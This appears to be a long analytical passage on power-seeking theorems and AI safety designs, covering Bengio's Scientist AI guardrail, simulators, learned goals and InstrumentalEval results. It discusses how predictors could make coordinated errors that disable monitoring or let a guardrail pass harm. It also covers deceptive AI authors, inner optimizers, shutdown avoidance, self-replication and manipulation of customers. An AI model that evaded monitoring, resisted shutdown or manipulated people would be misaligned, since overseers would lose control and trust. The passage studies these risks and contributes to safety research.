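*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best distribution under this objective gives each text a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(reward/β). This is the formula for the weighted sampler, with β as the temperature. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between the new distribution and this target. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so only the target maximizes the objective.

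To see the penalty's effect in the Pac-Man example, let β be 1, the ghost be worth 5, the cherry 10 and the apple 0. Leaving the base distribution unchanged scores 5.00, because its average reward is 5 and its penalty is zero. Always choosing the cherry has a reward of 10 and a penalty of 4.61, for a score of 5.39. Choosing the cherry 60 per cent of the time and the ghost 40 per cent scores 5.90, the highest possible score to two decimal places.

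Without the penalty, the optimal language model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or split it among any that tied. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. They argue that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and cite reports of less fluent and less varied text in tasks from translation to story generation. In their view, penalized training works because it brings the model closer to a target distribution, so the training is better described as Bayesian inference than as reward maximization.

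Inference may be a better description of the process than reinforcement learning, but the model is just as responsive to reward either way, because permuting the rewards changes the target distribution in the same way. Korbak and colleagues also point out that choosing a target distribution is separate from choosing how to approximate it. Developers might approximate the same target by changing the model's weights, or by leaving the weights alone and discarding unwanted samples. Two systems that behave identically could therefore be labelled differently, one as a reward-trained model and the other as a sampler with a filter, so knowing that a system "only samples" does not settle whether the theorem covers it.

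The formula also does not specify what the reward depends on. A reward for polite sentences makes the model retargetable over outputs, which is the less worrying kind of retargetability. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same identity for an agent's trajectories, with a reward that depends on the whole trajectory. If the trajectory includes states of the world that the agent's actions cause, conditioning on a high reward selects among outcomes.

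The sampler's behavior also depends on the weight of the penalty. The pseudonymous writer janus accepted the equivalence in 2022 but pointed out that AI companies used very small penalties, with a weight of 0.001 in one paper from Anthropic. In the Pac-Man example, a temperature that low would reduce the ghost's head start to 0.0046 units of utility, so the sampler would behave almost exactly like a maximizer. Janus added that developers stop training long before the model reaches the theoretical optimum, so the formula may not accurately describe the trained model.

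### Simulators and the characters they produce

A prompt can also condition a sampler. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by janus, compares language models to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person pursuing a goal, another person with opposite values, and a rock, so it would be a mistake to attribute either person's goal to the laws. The essay similarly distinguishes the *simulator*, the learned rule that extends a text, from its *simulacra*, the characters and processes in the text it generates.

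Because of this distinction, a sampler with no goal of its own can produce choices that the theorem covers. Suppose a prompt describes a skilled Pac-Man player and lists how much he values the ghost, the cherry and the apple. The model predicts that he takes his favourite outcome with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. Across the six ways of assigning the values to the outcomes, survival has a probability of 0.1 in two and 0.95 in the other four. This is the same four-to-two split as for a maximizer, because the model is predicting someone who responds to the value of outcomes. The count stays the same if a program carries out the predicted moves in a real game, even though the preferences belong to a character.

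Hubinger and colleagues make a corresponding exception for predictors. They imagine models that choose each output to be the best possible prediction and never distort an early output to make later predictions easier. They expect that such models would never, for example, turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that".

One reviewer of the essay thought its main thesis was wrong and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a perfect predictor would have to factor each product before seeing the answer. Predicting human text can therefore require more skill than humans have.

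A defender of the essay replied that it describes the process of generating text, in which the text so far is the state and the model supplies the rule for extending it. On this reading, the essay doesn't claim that the network simulates a miniature Earth to find the next word. Another commenter warned against inferring too much from the name, because what kind of models prediction training produces is an empirical question.

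The defender's reading seems right, but on that reading the essay explains only how goal-directed text can come from a rule with no goal. It doesn't establish that any particular network is such a rule. Yudkowsky's example shows that a sampler may have far more skill than the people whose writing it learned from, but it doesn't show that a network has a goal. The possibility of such skill makes it more important to know what a sampler's samples are directed toward.

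### What a base distribution learned from people might favour

In the calculation with the ghost, the base distribution strongly favoured death, which counteracted the tendency to survive. A distribution learned from human writing may instead strengthen that tendency. People generally try to stay alive, and many want money, allies and influence, so a model that predicts them well will often predict that they pursue these things. Stories about machines add to this, since fictional computers often resist being switched off, as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

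Suppose the base distribution gives the ghost 0.02 and each fruit 0.49. Adding the same utilities at T = 2 makes survival more likely than death in all six orders, compared with two when the ghost had 0.98. Even when the ghost has utility 10, Pac-Man survives with probability 0.69. At T = 1, survival is more likely in four of the six orders under both base distributions. Outside a range of low temperatures, the result depends much more on the base distribution than on the counting argument.

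A plain sampler could therefore tend strongly towards self-preservation without any reward, and for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. To find out whether it does, one would have to examine its samples in relevant situations, including when someone is about to switch it off. A story about a computer that resists shutdown is harmless as text, but it is more worrying if the model controls real software and continues the story by issuing commands.

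Hubinger and colleagues think the distribution of articles written exclusively by humans, even fairly unusual humans, is likely to be fairly safe. This is plausible for ordinary requests, since most people who want to survive and get ahead don't try to take over the world. But it is a judgement about the contents of human writing, and it does not show that a sampler of that writing has no tendency to seek power.

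They worry more that a request for very good work may lead the model to predict that an AI system wrote the work. In 1990, they point out, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose AI systems write 1 per cent of the papers in some field, and half of their papers reach a certain standard, compared with one in a thousand human papers. By Bayes' rule, a paper that reaches the standard then has an 83 per cent chance of having an AI author. If only one human paper in 100,000 reaches it, the chance is 99.8 per cent.

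The predicted author might be dangerous. In Hubinger and colleagues' main example, researchers ask a model for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year in the future. People are very unlikely to find one so soon. The model may therefore predict that the most likely source of such a document is a deceptive AI system that published it to manipulate readers, and output its best prediction of what that system would write. The training data need not contain any writing by such a system, because the model only has to assign some probability to its existence. The model can also be less capable than the system it imitates and still give advice that shouldn't be followed, as would a human researcher trying to act exactly as a malicious superintelligence would.

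Adding a condition can therefore change whose behaviour the sampler predicts, as well as the quality of the work. This is harder to notice when the condition comes from reward training, because a developer can read a prompt but can't tell from a reward which kinds of author the model now assigns the highest probability. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that many reward-trained models are still predictors of this kind, though they are unsure whether this is the best way to understand such models.

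*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes asking for work that humans would produce in a world without advanced AI. Training on texts labelled with their true dates and web addresses can make such conditions more precise, because a user can then specify when and where a document appeared. The approach works best for requests that people could plausibly have fulfilled. If a request is far beyond human ability, the model may find a hidden AI system to be a more likely author than a human. The paper also describes a case in which a model becomes convinced that it is predicting its own output. The base distribution then gives almost no guidance, because whatever the model writes next is an accurate prediction.

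## Approximate Bayesian posterior inference

A language model that learns from human writing may acquire the writers' goals along with their knowledge. Bayesian inference instead estimates the probability that a statement is true.

In the example with ten coins, the prior and the three heads fixed the probability of a fourth head at about 0.74. That probability would be the same if somebody stood to win a fortune on heads, or on tails, because Bayes' rule has no term for winnings. The theorem about retargetable choice rules therefore gives no reason to expect an exact posterior to favour staying switched on or gaining power.

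This relies on every question having a single correct answer. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues identify an exception for questions that assume something impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective equally well. An example is the probability that a coin's fourth toss lands heads given that its first toss landed both heads and tails. A system with a hidden preference could act on it when answering such questions without losing accuracy.

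Developers can try to ask only consistent questions, but contradictions aren't always obvious. For example, the paper suggests asking what would happen if the system's answer had no influence on the world, so that a forecast can't fulfil itself. That assumption might contradict what the data imply about how people use the system.

The posterior also gives cautious predictions, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Suppose two theories explain the data on a new compound equally well and have the same prior. One gives a probability of 0.9 that the compound is toxic, and the other gives 0.01. The posterior probability is the average, 0.455. Ordinary training rewards a network for fitting the data, which both theories do, so the network may learn the second theory and output 0.01.

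### Scattered and coordinated errors

Since nobody can average over every possible theory, the 2025 design approximates the result in two parts. A *world model* generates theories that explain the data. An *inference machine*, a neural network, learns to answer questions from examples simulated under those theories. Developers can simulate as many examples as their computing power allows, so Bengio and colleagues expect the answers to approach the exact posterior as computing power grows. They compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. With limited computing power, the system may miss a good theory altogether or get the details of one slightly wrong.

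Neither kind of error introduces a reward, but a set of errors can have the same effect as a preference. Suppose a predictor assesses 200 dangerous actions and wrongly calls ten of them safe. A plan to disable a company's monitoring requires ten particular actions from the list. If the errors are random, the chance that they match the plan exactly is about one in 22 quadrillion. A second predictor always makes its ten errors on those actions. If the mistakes are equally large, both predictors have the same loss, but only the second reliably calls every action in the plan safe.

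However, errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If the system failed to include the theory that the compound is toxic, it may wrongly approve every action that releases it. These errors all favor releasing the compound, although no goal produced them. The probability of such a pattern therefore depends on how many separate faults it requires, and a single fault can produce thousands of wrong answers.

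### The Scientist AI design

Bengio's organization, LawZero, is developing the Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the actions available to a system. LawZero aims to make the system highly intelligent while limiting its goal-directedness and affordances.

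In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the training data first go through a process called *contextualization*, which turns raw text into statements that are either true or false and records where each claim came from. For example, the false claim "The Earth is flat" becomes a true record that a particular website said so in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of executed programs and proven statements appear as plain facts.

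If a record reports that somebody made a claim, the system must also estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible reason the person made it. Suppose somebody floods the internet with flat-Earth articles. A language model trained on them becomes more likely to say that the Earth is flat, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues expect a system trained on contextualized data to learn more about the people who say so. Similarly, such a system would treat a story in which a computer begs to stay on as evidence about what people write rather than as a pattern to continue.

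The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Its training starts from random weights because a pre-trained language model could already have human-like goals. It keeps no memory between questions. A second component, the *Explainer*, suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. The Explainer is allowed to suggest misleading arguments because the predictor has to evaluate them before they affect the answer.

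Separate code called the *scaffold* decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor as a *guardrail* against a harmful event H that the designers specify, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. The predictor estimates the probability p of H both if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it raises the estimated log-odds of H, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α.

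If an answer raises the probability of harm from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, an increase of 0.70, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds the answer. An increase from one in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds by almost the same amount, so the guardrail also withholds an answer that doubles a very small risk.

The guardrail relies on the predictor to assess the effects of its own answers, so it can let harmful answers through if the predictor underestimates their harm. The paper calls a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. This limit applies to the whole period of use, while α applies to a single answer. The definition uses probabilities from the exact posterior, not from the predictor itself.

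### The bound on dangerous predictors

The paper's safety argument has three components, S1, S2 and S3. S1 restricts the argument to harms that a single error is unlikely to cause, because they require either many wrong safety judgements that fit together or a few extremely large errors. S2 is that, among predictors with similar loss, very few make the particular errors needed to cause such harms. S3 is that training doesn't favor those few. The paper's main reason for S3 is that training is consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

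To state this precisely, the paper divides predictors into *loss bands*, each containing the predictors whose loss falls within a narrow range. The loss is zero only for the exact posterior. The bound depends on two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band when training begins, under the random distribution from which the developers draw the initial network.
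- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every training step t,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the dangerous fraction starts at no more than R_shell and grows by a factor of at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average of the bands' resulting fractions, weighted by how likely training is to have reached each band, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

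In a hypothetical example, if R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and training increases the fraction at most 1,000 times, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻⁶. If training can increase the fraction 10⁹ times, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

An appendix gives a simpler result that doesn't need C_bad. If training reaches the exact posterior and using that posterior behind the guardrail keeps the risk within A_safe, then the final system is safe in the paper's sense. Theorem 5.26 is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before it reaches the exact posterior. In practice, these include any predictor that somebody could deploy.

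### The case for small factors

The paper illustrates S2 with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 initially healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure could be far off if the errors are correlated. If one faulty concept caused all 10,000 errors, and one predictor in 100 had that fault, the fraction would be 0.01.

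Appendix B replaces this estimate with a bound for each loss band. In simplified notation, the dangerous fraction is at most

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

The term dΨ measures how rare any one harmful pattern of errors is. Here d is roughly the number of questions on which the predictor can differ from the posterior, and N is the number of harmful patterns. K₀ accounts for an initial distribution that already favours these patterns, and K accounts for the effect of training. The bound is useful only if dΨ is larger than the other three terms combined.

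In the simplest case, a predictor's total error can be modelled as a vector of fixed length that points in a random direction in d dimensions. If d is 10,000 and 100 of those dimensions matter for the harm, then on average 1 per cent of the vector's squared length lies in the harmful dimensions. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 5 per cent, the paper's formula gives a dΨ of about 206, so one pattern has a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰.

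The other terms can use up this margin. Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to grow with the number of harmful dimensions, here 100, and not with d. If each were exactly 100 and K₀ were zero, the bound would be about 0.0016. Raising K alone to 107 would push the bound above 1. The real d is astronomically large, which could make the margin much larger, but only if errors are spread fairly evenly over the dimensions. If errors about harm hardly affect the loss, predictors in the same band can make large ones, and the average share of error in the harmful dimensions could be well above 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, there would be no bound. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a positive Ψ as an assumption.

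K is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which training can raise the fraction of dangerous predictors in a band. Suppose one predictor in a billion is dangerous in some band, but one in a million is dangerous among those with a particular pattern of gradients. If that pattern is the most informative feature the training process responds to, training can raise the dangerous fraction at most 1,000 times, so K is about 6.9. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether gradients and similar features predict membership of a stand-in dangerous group among predictors with equal loss, and searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it. Sampling random initial networks reveals little about the bands where trained predictors end up, because such networks almost never have a low loss.

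### Two counting arguments

The power-seeking theorems state that most goals favour keeping options open. This is compatible with the safety argument's conclusion that few predictors are dangerous, because that conclusion is about the proportion of predictors, not of goals.

Suppose a loss band contains a trillion predictors, of which 1,000 pursue goals in the world, and 900 of those, or 90 per cent, would avoid shutdown because of their goals. If all the predictors in the band are equally likely, the chance of getting one that avoids shutdown is less than one in a billion. But if training makes each goal-directed predictor a billion times as likely as each of the others, the chance is about 45 per cent.

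Turner and colleagues use a symmetry of the environment to prove their count, but they need a separate argument that real goals resemble a random member of an orbit. Theorem 5.26 starts with the distribution that training actually produces, which is the right one for predicting what developers will get, but it doesn't prove that dangerous predictors are rare or that training leaves them rare. The two factors represent those claims, and the evidence for them is informal.

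Belrose and Pope's example of networks that do well on new data is a reason for caution here too. Only a fraction of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the possible ways to answer 100 new yes-or-no questions get at least 90 right, but trained networks often do so because architecture and training favour regular functions over arbitrary ones. A property can therefore be extremely rare among all possible functions but common among trained networks.

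That doesn't imply that dangerous predictors will be common, because the regularity that helps a network generalize usually comes from the world it learns about. But a coordinated error can be more regular than scattered ones. "Underestimate harm whenever the question concerns monitoring" is one short rule, whereas ten unrelated mistakes need ten exceptions. If training favours short rules, it may favour the coordinated predictor over a scattered one with the same loss. In the paper's terms, this would show up as a large K or K₀. Bengio and colleagues reply that it is difficult to keep a harmful pattern consistent with paraphrases, implications and contradictions, and that the loss penalizes inconsistencies. This reply is stronger against a crude rule than against a small bias in one widely used concept.

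### Inner optimizers

Training could also produce an inner optimizer, and training a network to predict people makes this somewhat more likely. No practical network can simulate a person's brain, so a network might instead predict a chess player's moves by working out what the player wants and then searching for good moves. Training would then reward the network for learning to plan, but not for having a goal of its own.

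Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound applies whatever the cause of the errors. An inner optimizer that causes the specified harm must still make the predictor underestimate that harm across many safety questions, so it is already included in the theorem's dangerous fraction. Because the predictor has no memory between questions, the optimizer would also have to recognize from each question alone how to contribute to its plan. They add in a 2025 paper that planning a takeover would use computing capacity that the network needs for prediction, which should increase the network's loss.

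The bound formally includes inner optimizers, but including them may make the factors large. A planner already used to predict people might need only a small change to pursue its own goal, and that one change could coordinate thousands of answers. This could also take little computing capacity if the planner was needed anyway and followed its own goal only on rare questions. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a random initial network is very unlikely to have a persistent goal and that the exact posterior has none. They locate the difficulty in the training between the two.

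### Knowledge the system can't put into words

The guardrail works only if asking the predictor about harm reveals what its network has learned about harm. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* shows how this can fail, using two models that make the same inferences from the same world model. One translates the question into a logical statement and reports whether its inferences support that statement. The other outputs the answer it infers a human would give. If people answered every training question correctly, the two models would give the same answers in training. They would give different answers about a danger that both had inferred but people hadn't recognized.

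Contextualization addresses this by writing "this action is safe" and "an expert said that this action is safe" in different forms. But the data rarely show directly whether a contested claim is true, so the network has to learn what the factual form means from how claims fit together. The same claim appears in measurements, translations, contradictions and reports from many sources. Bengio and colleagues expect a wrong interpretation to explain this material less well, which they present as an assumption for developers to test. If the network learned to read "this action is safe" as "a careful expert would call this action safe", it would misjudge every danger that experts overlook.

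The Explainer provides some protection, because its intermediate statements are in ordinary language and the predictor has to give them consistent probabilities. A hidden reason that the system can express should therefore appear in some explanations, where people can inspect it. The paper acknowledges that a network may also contain beliefs that it can't express this way, but argues that these are dangerous only if they lead to a coordinated pattern of wrong safety judgements. Protection against them therefore depends again on C_bad and R_shell.

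### Strategic agents inside hypotheses

Even the exact posterior could be a problem, because it averages over hypotheses, and some of them describe worlds that contain agents with plans. Paul Christiano raised this concern in 2016 about the universal prior, which considers every computer program that could have generated the data and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. A short program could describe a simple world where intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might make the program's output match our observations until people rely on its predictions, then change it to influence what people do.

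The 2025 paper replies that adding an agent to a theory makes it longer, and each extra bit halves its prior probability. If a hostile theory is 20 bits longer than an honest one and fits the past equally well, it gets about a millionth of the honest theory's weight. Further data won't reduce that weight while the two make the same predictions, but the hostile theory can change any reported probability by only about one part in a million. Many hostile theories together could have more influence.

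This reply works best for an agent attached to an otherwise ordinary theory. It works less well in Christiano's scenario, where the agents evolve from simple rules and so need few bits to describe. Bengio and colleagues' second point is more relevant here. Running such a world long enough for its inhabitants to evolve and plan would take an enormous amount of computation. A system with limited computing power couldn't work out the theory's predictions, so it would probably give the theory little weight. If this is right, the approximation protects against a problem in the exact posterior, although the safety argument otherwise treats that posterior as the safe target. The 2025 paper says the threat needs more research.

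The 2026 paper adds that if a theory involving a malicious agent became important, people could find it by asking the system to explain the data. The posterior would also predict harm from the agent, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This is convincing for a theory that accurately describes the agent's effects on our world, but less convincing for Christiano's case, in which the agents control the theory's predictions and could make it predict that a harmful action is safe.

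Theorem 5.26 offers no protection in that case, because the exact posterior also determines which predictors count as dangerous. If the posterior wrongly rates an action as safe, a predictor that matches it also counts as safe. The same is true when the dataset lacks evidence of a hazard. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. They also require that nobody choose the prior or data to produce a particular outcome.

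### What the guarantee leaves out

Much of the design doesn't exist yet. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as underway and say it is still an open problem to get accurate answers about what would happen if the system gave a different forecast.

The guardrail's designers also have to show that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk, because the theorem doesn't establish this. Suppose α is 0.1 and 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05. The guardrail releases all of them. If the increases add up, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 148. The designers also have to check that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which it may not be if the answer is a flood warning.

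The argument excludes honest mistakes, misuse, hostile queries and interactions between several predictors. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, said critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice and worry that it could arrive too late to matter.

The paper also doesn't address the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, which Bengio described in the interview as the next step in the research. An agent could use the predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose based on those probabilities. Bengio expects a modified form of training to provide similar guarantees for such an agent. But as with the robot's owner and his predictor, the power-seeking theorems could apply to the agent even if every probability was exactly right.

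## Training that can turn a predictor into an agent

The power-seeking theorems are about how many reward functions lead to power-seeking, but a developer chooses one reward function for a purpose, trains a model on it and deploys that model.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close this gap by keeping the training reward fixed and counting the goals a system could have learned from it. The developers don't choose the learned goal, which the paper models as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour during training optimal.

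Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fitted the agent's behavior. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the designers train the robot from the earlier example in one building and then move it to another. The new hall has an off switch and several doors to rooms the robot has never seen, so the training rewards don't show what those rooms are worth to it.

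Krakovna and Kramar start with a compatible goal that makes pressing the switch optimal and swap the reward of the off state with that of a *recurrent state*, a state the agent can return to indefinitely. Under their assumptions, the new goal fits the training data equally well but makes pressing the switch suboptimal. By Theorem 2, n suitable recurrent states allow n such swaps. The theorem about retargetable choice rules then implies that at least n times as many compatible goals favour staying on as favour switching off. With nine suitable rooms, at least 90 per cent of the compatible goals that favour either option favour staying on.

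Under Proposition 3, a recurrent state is suitable if its discounted visits add up to more than 1. A visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ⁻¹, where γ is the discount rate. The visits are added up because the robot receives a recurrent state's reward at every visit, but receives the off state's reward only once. If the robot needs two steps to reach a workshop and then stays there, the sum is γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be above 0.5. If it needs four steps to reach a room and can return only every third step, the sum is γ³/(1 − γ³), so γ must be above about 0.79. As γ rises, more rooms qualify and the guaranteed majority grows.

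The robot here receives the off state's reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model an agent that has shut down keeps collecting the same reward. This change makes the result depend heavily on another assumption, that no reward is negative. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot can either switch off or stay in a dock next door. The two states have rewards of 1 and 2, in either order. Staying in the dock is worth 9 or 18, and switching off is worth at most 1.8, so the robot stays on in both cases. Subtracting 3 from both rewards leaves their ranking unchanged, but staying in the dock is then worth −18 or −9, and switching off is worth at least −1.8, so the robot switches off in both cases.

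Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the robot can't get from the new hall to any state it visited during training. The argument seems to need the reverse too, that the robot couldn't get to the new hall from any of those states. Suppose the robot walked past a door to the new hall every day during training. If its goal had put an enormous reward behind the door, going through would have been optimal, so the robot's behaviour rules that goal out even though it never saw the other side.

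The most doubtful assumption is that training picks one of the compatible goals uniformly at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) objects to this as it does to treating permutations as equally likely. It adds that modern AI systems learn general features and apply them to new cases, much as a person who has learned about theft and snakes would leave an unattended albino snake alone even if she had never seen one.

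CoinRun supports this objection more than it supports a uniform draw. The agent ran to the end of the level, a simple goal that had always coincided with reward during training. A random assignment of rewards to the new states would more likely have sent it somewhere arbitrary. The example still shows that training can produce a goal nobody intended.

An agent can still be likely to avoid shutdown even if its goal isn't drawn uniformly. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown has exactly n counterparts that don't, and training makes that goal w times as likely as each counterpart. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is then n/(n + w). With n = 9, this is 90 per cent for w = 1, 75 per cent for w = 3, and 10 per cent for w = 81. The value of w depends on what the system learned about shutdown and similar situations, which the theorem does not specify.

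### A learned goal or a set of habits

Krakovna and Kramar also assume in their model that the agent learns a goal and acts on it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the way reinforcement learning works doesn't imply that a trained system will have reward itself as its goal, although many people expected that it would.

The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely in similar situations if it led to reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later find out that the button causes these changes. But training has never strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of the button, so the discovery gives the robot no reason to press it.

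Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a level, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for genetic fitness, but most people care about many other things. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but the proofs require conditions, such as trying every action, that a system in the real world can't safely meet.

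Turner had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts with a pretrained language model. Such a model's training text covers rewards, graders and tests, so from the start of reinforcement learning it may reason about how someone will score its work. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, training can strengthen it. A goal of getting reward is therefore more plausible for language models than for the robot, though still not inevitable.

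The essay therefore gives reason to doubt that a system maximizes a reward function just because developers trained it on that function. Turner still thinks trained systems can have goals. He expects a sufficiently intelligent trash robot to want the trash put away, and argues that it would avoid pressing its own reward button because that might change what it wants. This is an instrumental convergence argument about a learned goal, so the essay is compatible with Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the agent has a learned goal.

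A less capable system may have only habits. The rule "grab trash when it is within reach" doesn't rank the rooms in a new building. A robot with only this rule might wander around the hall, or press the off switch because it looks like a bottle cap. The robot wouldn't assign values to the off state and the workshop that could be swapped, so Krakovna and Kramar's theorem wouldn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require a goal, so it could still apply to the process that trained the robot. If rewarding the robot for touching walls would have given it wall-touching habits, its training is retargetable to some extent. Whether that retargetability extends to the robot staying on depends on how its habits affect where it ends up.

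### How outcomes enter a language model's training

Language models usually go through several kinds of training. At each stage, one can ask whether permuting the values developers assign to outcomes could change which outcomes the model brings about.

In next-token training, they could not, because the text already exists and the model is retargetable only over its outputs.

The same is usually true of training on human preferences. A rater may prefer a reply because she expects it to help someone, but the score depends on what she reads, not on whether the reply helps.

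This changes if the score arrives after the reply has had an effect. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a subscription, and the company rewards replies that are followed by a renewal. If 40 per cent of customers renew after a plain answer and 60 per cent after a manipulative one, training favours manipulation. If the company instead rewarded cancellations, training would favour the plain answer. The company has created a targeting parameter over outcomes, but only over what the customer does next.

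Reinforcement learning doesn't always introduce such a parameter either. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer to a problem in a field such as mathematics or coding. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, write a simplified version of the objective as the average of

f(y, y\*)

where y is the model's answer, y\* is the reference and f is the checking program. If the model only writes text, staying switched on after the answer earns it nothing. Training does reward early reasoning steps for leading to a correct final answer, so the model learns to choose words for their later effects. But those effects are within its own output.

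Training clearly has a targeting parameter over outcomes when the model uses tools over many steps and its reward depends on the final result, such as a working program or money in an account. Swapping the rewards of two possible end states changes which actions the training strengthens. Training can strengthen an early action because of what that action makes possible much later.

Longer tasks can also increase the benefit of avoiding interruption. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance at every step that somebody stops the run, and finishing the task earns a reward of 1. Preventing interruptions then raises the expected reward from about 0.90 to 1 for a 10-step task, and from about 0.37 to 1 for a 100-step task.

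Training strengthens an action that prevents interruptions only if the model sometimes tries it and it works. Training won't strengthen such actions if nobody interrupts the training run, or if the reward function deducts enough for blocking an interruption. A penalty for moving away from the base distribution can also make training strengthen them less. The model's response to an interruption after deployment then depends on how its training generalizes, which is the problem Krakovna and Kramar study.

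Developers can also try to train for preferences that don't rank states. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to prefer one history to another only if both have the same length. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. The ideal agent chooses each length half the time and collects as many coins as it can within that length. Since it doesn't prefer longer runs, it has no reason to prolong them. Thorstad objects that this makes the agent less useful, because a longer run may let it collect far more coins.

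A program can also put a language model inside a planning loop. The program prompts the model for several plans and a prediction of each plan's outcome, scores the predictions by a fixed rule, and carries out the highest-scoring plan. This is close to what Turner described on AXRP, where an AI receives a rule and works out which of the outcomes it could bring about is best. The rule is a targeting parameter over outcomes, and the program's owner can change it without retraining the model. The theorem can therefore cover the loop even if the model has only had next-token training. However, the loop can choose only from the plans the model suggests. If one suggested plan in 100 keeps the system running, a set of five independent suggestions will contain no such plan about 95 per cent of the time.

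### Experiments on language models

In early experiments in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about whether they wanted to gain power and wealth, survive, and keep their present goals. They found that training on human preferences made models express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. But a model that has learned from human writing can state such a desire without acting on it.

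In their 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He and colleagues developed a broader test, InstrumentalEval, to find out whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks test whether a model will evade shutdown, hack computer systems, run copies of itself, hide unwanted behaviour, appear aligned for strategic reasons, or deceive.

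Alparslan and colleagues used it to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of training. They gave every version the same tasks, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed the behaviour in question. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses as a check.

| Stage of training | Tasks showing the behaviour | Rate | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
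| After training on example replies | 19 of 76 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After training on preferences | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The rate rose during preference training, before any reinforcement learning, and later fell to less than half its starting value. Neither change confirms or refutes the power-seeking theorems, because the preference data and the answer checker assign values to text rather than to its effects in the world. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking answers to maths and coding problems gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself.

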